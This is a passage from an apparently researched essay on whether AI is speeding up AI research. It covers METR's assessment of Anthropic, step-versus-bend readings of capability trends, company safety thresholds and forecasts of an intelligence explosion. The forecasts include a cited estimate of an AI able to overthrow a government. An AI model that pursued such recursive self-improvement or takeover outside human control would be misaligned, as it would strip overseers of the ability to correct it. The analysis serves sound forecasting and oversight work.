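| Work can partly replace experiments (σ = 0.7) | 2.5 to 3 times | 12 to 26 times |
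| Work is a poor replacement for experiments (σ = 0.5) | 2.5 to 3 times | Impossible |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base the 1.7-fold rise on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for much less, perhaps because Anthropic had one unusually good idea or trained on more chips than usual, researchers may have sped up far less than Cotra thinks.

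The last three rows use the equation from Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights for researchers' work and computing power. When σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of software progress, which isn't enough to produce most of a doubling in overall progress. So if AI did cause that much of the speedup, σ must be above roughly 0.6, and the strictest version of the chip bottleneck is wrong. That would be useful evidence about σ, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check those reasons.

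Cotra's steps can also be used to work forwards from a researcher speed-up to the speed of AI progress. With her assumptions, and ignoring the correction for harder ideas, Kwa's researcher speed-up of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The speed-up of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in March makes overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

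Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are hard to reconcile, although Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding, while Cotra wrote in November, when staff had newer models. Both could be right if the speed-up roughly quadrupled in about half a year. Staff's own estimates did triple between March and November, from 4 to 12, but Anthropic collected the March figure in a poll and the later one is informal. Alternatively, progress may have sped up by less than METR's central estimate. If it sped up by 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, a researcher speed-up of 2.1 to 2.6 would be enough to explain it.

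## Has AI progress sped up, and is it a step or a bend?

Capability scores have changed pace at least twice since 2023. They began to climb faster across the industry in 2024, when AI could do little for researchers, and at Anthropic in late 2025, when Claude was already writing most of the company's code. METR measured the second change and Cotra reasoned backward from it, but people still disagree about what caused it and whether it is a step or a bend.

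### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 test, which found separate trends for reasoning models and other models, used four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

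A flexible curve can pass close to every known score and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested how well the curves forecast. It fitted each curve to the early scores only (up to June 2024 for the capabilities index) and compared the curve's predictions with the later scores. Then it added one more score to the fit and repeated the test. Epoch judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the following six months.

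Many curves give similar forecasts over so short a time. If an index reads 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years, a straight line fitted to those readings predicts 126.1 half a year later, while steady growth of 10 percent a year predicts 126.9. This is why Epoch could reject a single straight line on three of its measures but couldn't choose among the upward curves. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it is weak evidence about whether it will keep speeding up.

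WeirdML was the only one of the four measures whose scores were best forecast by a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

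Reasoning models probably caused the bend. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text at the end of that stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't capture anything a model gains in this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates some of his figures.

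| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, although the two were equally good at predicting text. Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.5 points a year at the time, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised the score by about as much as a year of progress. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored 12 points less than o3.

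AI assistance probably didn't cause this bend. Experienced programmers in METR's first trial, months later, were still slower with AI than without it. Epoch estimates that the new trend was two to three times as steep as the old one, so a change in training methods can more than double the pace of progress without much help from AI. A later doubling isn't enough to show that the feedback loop has begun.

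The growth of METR's time horizon sped up over the same years. Between 2019 and 2024 the horizon doubled about every seven months. For the period since 2023, Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second. The two periods overlap and METR revised its method in January 2026, so the comparison doesn't show exactly when growth sped up.

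The time horizon has also become less useful for detecting another change. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing a task about 40 hours long, but the longest task in METR's collection was 30 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

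### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic uses data that outsiders don't normally see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

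METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A confidence interval does not include uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would mean almost no acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

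METR's overall judgement that progress has roughly doubled also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It also says that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so full publication might not have settled the matter.

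Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that member's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team also hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

The guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It also found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right about the cause, the acceleration came from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

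### Mythos with and without the unreleased models

Mythos Preview first made the question of a step or a bend urgent. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. At the old rate, that 8-point gain would have taken six months.

Anthropic calculated how much growth had sped up for two possible starting dates. If the change began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, growth rose more than fourfold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. There are so few models after either date that one high score could change either estimate a lot.

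Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line, which looked like evidence for a step. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.

Todd considered several explanations that spring. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind. It might have trained Mythos with far more computing power than usual, since the model cost about five times as much to use and so was perhaps five times as large. The model might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that carry over to longer and longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible and suggested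 watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

METR's chart included unreleased Anthropic models as well as public ones, and the unreleased models kept climbing steeply after Mythos, which a step alone can't explain. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that even in early November, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a step and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

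METR (2026) identifies one of those hidden models, "Model 3 Early" in its assessment, as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, along with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

Newer scores allow the same comparison without METR's chart. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and that Kaplan's December article mentions an internal model at 186.3. The table extends two trends from Mythos Preview's score of 161 on 7 April. In the first, Mythos was only a step, so growth returns to 15.5 points a year. In the second, growth continues at 28.8 points a year.

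| Model | Date | Mythos was only a step | Growth stays at the faster rate | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Released 9 November 2026 | 170 | 178 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | Mentioned 4 December 2026 | 171 | 180 | 186.3 |

Both models score far above what a pure step would produce. The starting score of 161 is approximate because it comes from reading a chart, and Anthropic may have rescaled its index since April. But even if 161 were 5 points too low, both models would still be well above a pure step. Public models alone now point to faster growth after Mythos, although they didn't in the spring.

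The data could show both a step and a bend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure is 1.69 if the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to learn to use it. On this reading, a larger model caused the jump, and using that model inside the company caused some of the faster growth.

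dprkay also separated Anthropic's model families. The Opus models had been gaining 34.8 points a year and the larger Mythos models 27 to 29. The smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones at those rates, so at least one of the rates has to change. dprkay suspects that the Opus models were catching up by learning from the output of Mythos, a gain that would end once they had caught up. A trend line through both families would count part of this temporary gain as lasting growth.

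dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If the line keeps getting steeper every few months, the bends add up to accelerating growth. Fitting a single new line from October 2025 would hide this, because it averages the slower and faster months.

### What else could have caused it?

Computing power is the simplest alternative explanation. If a company normally triples the computing power of its best model every year, but one year uses nine times as much as the year before, it gets a year of growth early. Scores jump, then rise more slowly than usual until the normal growth in computing power catches up. To produce a lasting bend, computing power would have to keep growing faster than before.

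METR is confident that it didn't, although METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among its main findings. Kaplan's December article supports this conclusion. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. He adds that outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power behind Claude.

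The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Mythos and Fable could still be above that limit. In the spring, Greenblatt had guessed that training Mythos took 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's statement therefore makes it hard to attribute the whole year's progress to larger training runs, but an unusually large run could still explain the jump at Mythos. The statement also doesn't cover the compute used for experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

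A new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, is a more serious rival explanation, because it explained the bend of 2024. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and because OpenAI was then ahead, the industry's trend did too. Anthropic's trend also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025. If the new training method had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same amount. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's bend may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

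This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. If the leading models now gain about 29 points a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, and a 1.4-fold speed-up implies about 21. The earlier rate is higher in the second case, as one would expect if OpenAI had already sped up by then.

Kaplan's figures count somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, so Anthropic was already making large gains from post-training by early 2025, well before its trend bent. Later that year it may have expanded reinforcement learning much further, but nobody outside the company can check.

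The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 5 percent of the computing power for a training run. Without a larger total budget, a company can double the computing power for reinforcement learning only four times, to 80 percent. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, and progress should slow unless something replaces it. dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. On a chart covering ten years, the result would look like a step spread over two or three years, much like the effect of computers on American productivity. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should stay fast or get faster as the models improve.

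Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. But he argues that people who doubt AI added much research labour must then raise their estimate of the returns to research (r) over that period, because the same effort produced more progress than expected. This is weaker evidence about future returns, because an unusually productive method can stop yielding gains.

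OpenAI offers a partial test, since its researchers also have strong coding agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) interprets data that OpenAI published in November as evidence against METR's conclusions. Researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900 percent since July, and code per person had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI.

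The number of experiments has stayed flat, as one would expect if chips were the bottleneck. This doesn't show that progress is flat, because AI may help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one. To test METR's explanation properly, OpenAI would have to let an outside group compare the scores of its internal models over time, as Anthropic did.

Companies may also have become better at the tests themselves. They can train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and the gains may not carry over to other work. METR's figures cover only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how they relate to broader ability. Benchmark makers also write harder tests when models master the old ones. dprkay suggests that this could make an index tend towards a straight line, however the models' underlying abilities are changing.

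### Telling the shapes apart in time

It takes months to tell the old trend from the new one. At 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, they move apart by about 1.1 points a month, so if each score is uncertain by 3 points, a single model's score can't distinguish them for nearly three months. Ruling out a step takes longer, because a step and a bend give the same score at some point, as in the six-month example. Companies release only a few leading models in that time.

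Release dates add another error, because a model can be ready well before it is released. METR had recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and at the faster rate the index rises nearly 4 points in seven weeks. The delay distorts the slope only if it varies, since a constant delay moves the whole curve to the right. For example, if one model is ready in January and released in April, and the next is ready in July and released in August, the models are six months apart but their releases are four months apart, so progress appears to be 1.5 times as fast as it is. Dates from inside the company avoid this problem.

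More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because researchers see each gain sooner. Epoch AI repeated its test after filling in a score for each day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

Saturated benchmarks cause errors at the top of the scale. Epoch's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

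Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model correctly answers 50 percent of the questions whose difficulty equals its ability. A model one unit better answers 73 percent of them correctly, one three units better 95 percent, and one five units better 99 percent. On a test of 100 such questions, the first unit of improvement adds 23 correct answers, while the last two add only four. At that point, a few faulty questions can hide a real improvement or create a false one.

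METR notes that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated. Harder benchmarks fix this only if enough older models are also tested on them, because those results are needed to place the new scores on the old scale.

Better benchmarks wouldn't show why progress had sped up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures for that purpose. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and that little data exists on other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. These are the measures that bear most directly on the shape of progress:

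| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks AI has taken over, and where people have become the bottleneck |
| Number of researchers | Whether faster progress comes from hiring |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether it has moved chips to experiments or to a new kind of training |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff | Whether machines are replacing research labour |
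| Trials that compare people with and without AI | How large the researcher speed-up is |

If scores rose twice as fast while hiring and computing power grew as before, and researchers spent less and less time on work that AI can do, AI assistance would be the likely cause. If scores sped up just after a company moved a large share of its chips to reinforcement learning, the likely cause would be the new method. Companies could collect most of these figures every month, so a change in the causes of progress might be visible before there were enough new models to show a bend. Chan, Padarath and their colleagues stress that no single measure is enough. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, perhaps to be published as industry totals.

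Anthropic has begun to publish a few such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates computing power, AI's share of research, and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Outsiders have yet to verify the allocation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

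### When does a company have to say so?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written definitions of fast progress into their safety policies, so the choice of measure and baseline has practical consequences. Cotra summarises the two conditions in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The first is that the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

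The baseline in Anthropic's policy differs from METR's, which is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for part of the period, its policy sets a higher bar than METR's comparison. The word "sustained" keeps a brief jump from raising the policy's baseline.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used two thresholds. The lower one was a researcher speed-up. A model reached it if, compared with 2024, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model could reach the higher one either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. That pace is a fivefold progress speed-up, and a one-off step wouldn't meet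 the requirement. Anthropic's threshold is lower and would normally give an earlier warning.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

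METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The measurements can't settle a disagreement this narrow, because METR's later confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to tell 1.97 from 2. METR has a stronger complaint about reporting, because the public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

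Anthropic's other evidence had weakened by then. The essay *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because models had saturated its best task-based tests. METR (2026) had already criticised the previous report, from February, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

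In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress. Counting expected progress lets the company respond before a bend is clear in the scores, but outsiders can't check the forecast until the next models arrive.

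## What do forecasts say about the next few years?

Forecasters looking at much the same evidence in November 2026 disagreed widely about timing. Some thought AI might well outdo top human experts at nearly everything before 2028, while others expected full automation around 2040. Most accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but they disagree about whether the speed-up will keep reinforcing itself, and whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else.

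### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson released his model in January 2023, before the surge in AI investment. According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts from a guess that training an AI able to do every human job would take about 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of the time, compared with about 10²⁴ for GPT-4. An AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, would take less. Davidson guessed that the gap between the 20 percent AI and the 100 percent AI was between 1 and 9 factors of ten, most likely about 4. He expected effective compute to grow roughly tenfold a year for some time, and at that pace a gap of 4 factors of ten takes four years to cross. His median estimate for crossing the gap was about three years, with AI doing much of the research by then.

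The final stage is fast because a company could run so many AI researchers. In one of Davidson's examples, 20,000 people double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 person-years of work. By the time AI can do their jobs, the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million person-years. But a tenth of the chips that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish in about two weeks if they never duplicated one another's work. Davidson says it would take them about a month.

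In the median scenario of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, AI reaches human level around 2043 and becomes superintelligent 1 to 12 months later. Scott Alexander tried other settings in an online version of the model. Most changed the date but still produced an intelligence explosion. The explosion disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing or that the slowest tasks hold up everything else. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" settings, for reasons he couldn't pin down.

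Davidson assumed that investors would recognise AI's potential around 2034, but they did so about a decade earlier. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are now investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. AI research may also be automated well before most other work, so a model that tracks the share of all jobs AI can do could miss the start of the feedback loop. The three-year estimate remains untested, because there is no agreed date on which AI became able to do 20 percent of jobs.

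### How much progress could fit into one year?

In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what happens once AI does all of the software research, without estimating when that will be. They assumed a fixed supply of chips. The result depends mainly on three guesses: how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, how high r is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20 percent. A year's progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from chips.

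A company that keeps up the doubled pace METR measured makes two years' progress in one. Three years' progress in one therefore isn't far beyond what Anthropic may already be doing, although Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing. Ten years' progress in one would be a much greater acceleration. Either way, the burst would end as software neared its limits. It would look like a large step on a chart covering several decades, but people living through it would see accelerating growth.

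Tasks that AI can't do won't necessarily prevent the burst. Chan and colleagues describe a result by Davidson and co-authors that an explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over tasks quickly enough in both software and hardware research. The remaining human tasks limit the pace at any given time, but that limit keeps rising as AI takes over more of them. Nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard, so the result doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

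### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In its faster version, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind that speed.

The forecast splits the takeoff into four stages. A *superhuman coder* matches a company's best engineer at the coding in AI research but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its researchers. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best person at AI research, and *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task.

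Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach each stage without AI's help or more chips. They then divided each estimate by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up software progress. The multiplier rises during each stage.

| Stage | Time for people alone | Multiplier, start to end | Time if the multiplier stayed at its starting value | Gap between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
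| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 5 months |

Taken at face value, these medians imply that 118 years of human work would be done in 13 months. The curve has no sudden jump, but it is steep because the multiplier grows faster than the amount of work. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the last stage alone would take almost four years.

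The first multiplier already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but progress only 5 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The later multipliers are based on much less evidence. They come partly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and the 80 percent range for the "95 years" runs from 2.4 years to a million. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

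The dates have moved back and forth since the scenario came out. At that time, 2027 was its authors' most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to provide less of a speed-up before coding was fully automated.

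New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Between those two estimates, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than previously assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

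METR's assessment changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and each of them sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They were surprised because even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They estimate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, although progress on other measures was still behind that timeline in the summer.

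A surprise that large can mean the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong. They checked the new date with several methods.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential through the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
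| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. So a date in 2027 or 2028 requires only that the current faster trend continue, not an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop from automation matters more for what happens afterwards.

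The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's analysis of those figures. The full model gives the earliest date, but the runs it keeps are from the unlikely extreme of its own predictions, and its other assumptions may be wrong there too.

The automation trend shows how much the choice of curve matters. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from about 1 percent in February or March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Treating the rise as taking six months, at least three curves fit both figures:

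| Assumption | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle | 92% | More than 99% |
| Straight line | 51% | 76% |
| AI takes over a quarter of the remaining work every six months | 45% | 59% |

Jones and Tonetti found the third pattern, in which a steady fraction of the remaining work is automated each year, in seventy years of American automation. AI performance on individual benchmarks has tended to follow the S-shaped curve. Two data points are too few to show which pattern research will follow.

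### After METR's assessment

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Extending her calculation shows what compounding would take. On her assumptions, doubling the pace of progress required researchers to work 6 to 9 times as fast, before any correction for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling it again, to four times the old pace, would require software progress to be 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it used to be and researchers to work 30 to 49 times as fast, which is another fivefold gain in their speed. The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff tripled between March and November. If it kept growing at that rate, the next doubling of the pace would take about a year. That would still be very fast acceleration, but it isn't obviously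 fast enough to reach superintelligence in the same year.

Davidson argues that the new evidence should change two forecasts by different amounts. He now thinks that AI will do all AI research much sooner than he had expected, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He breaks the loop into three links:

1. Better models supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger to him than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a big rise in labour.
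2. More labour produces more research, even if the number of chips doesn't change. Here Davidson has changed his mind only a little. In his view the doubled pace rules out the severest chip bottlenecks, but a milder one could still appear later.
3. More research produces better models. He thinks this link is a bit stronger too, because of the gains from reinforcement learning.

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

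His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel agrees with Ord that there is little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields, but he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mainly want a recipe that works, and a lot of their progress comes from persistently trying combinations of known ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

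The comparison is good evidence that AI can go from weak to superhuman within a few years at problems with a clear goal. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI research would go afterwards. A model can check a proof quickly, but testing whether a training recipe works at full scale requires training a large model. AI companies can't run those tests in parallel without more chips.

Patel's forecast is also narrower than it first seems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is totally wrong to think GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He is counting on automated AI research to supply those abilities.

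Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's measurement of progress towards automating AI research doesn't show how easily the resulting AI would master other fields. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often argue that other fields need data that AI companies can't collect quickly. If they are right, AI research could speed up abruptly while AI improved only gradually at tasks like running a hospital. Tadepalli also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks.

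In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil argues for a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He doubts that AI could improve itself by many factors of ten with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher estimate.

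Erdil is also the lead author of the 2024 study that put r for image recognition above 1. The two positions are compatible, because that estimate comes from years when researchers kept getting more chips.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion by then at 20 percent, and the two agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 percent isn't huge. They differ much more on the most likely outcome, because Erdil spreads his remaining 80 percent over decades.

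Gradual progress could still produce powerful AI soon. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that progress would be continuous, now gives one of the shorter forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if development doesn't slow down.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, gives scenarios instead of dates.

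In the first scenario, progress follows an S-shaped curve and flattens, perhaps because the judgement of a great researcher can't be learned by adding computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic doesn't think this is likely, since every capability it can measure has so far followed the same trend. That is a fair reason to expect the trend to continue for the next few months, but an S-shaped curve also looks like steady or accelerating growth until shortly before it flattens.

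In the second scenario, gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believed in June that it was probably heading into this scenario. Its bottlenecks included code review and its capacity to pursue all the new ideas its staff were producing.

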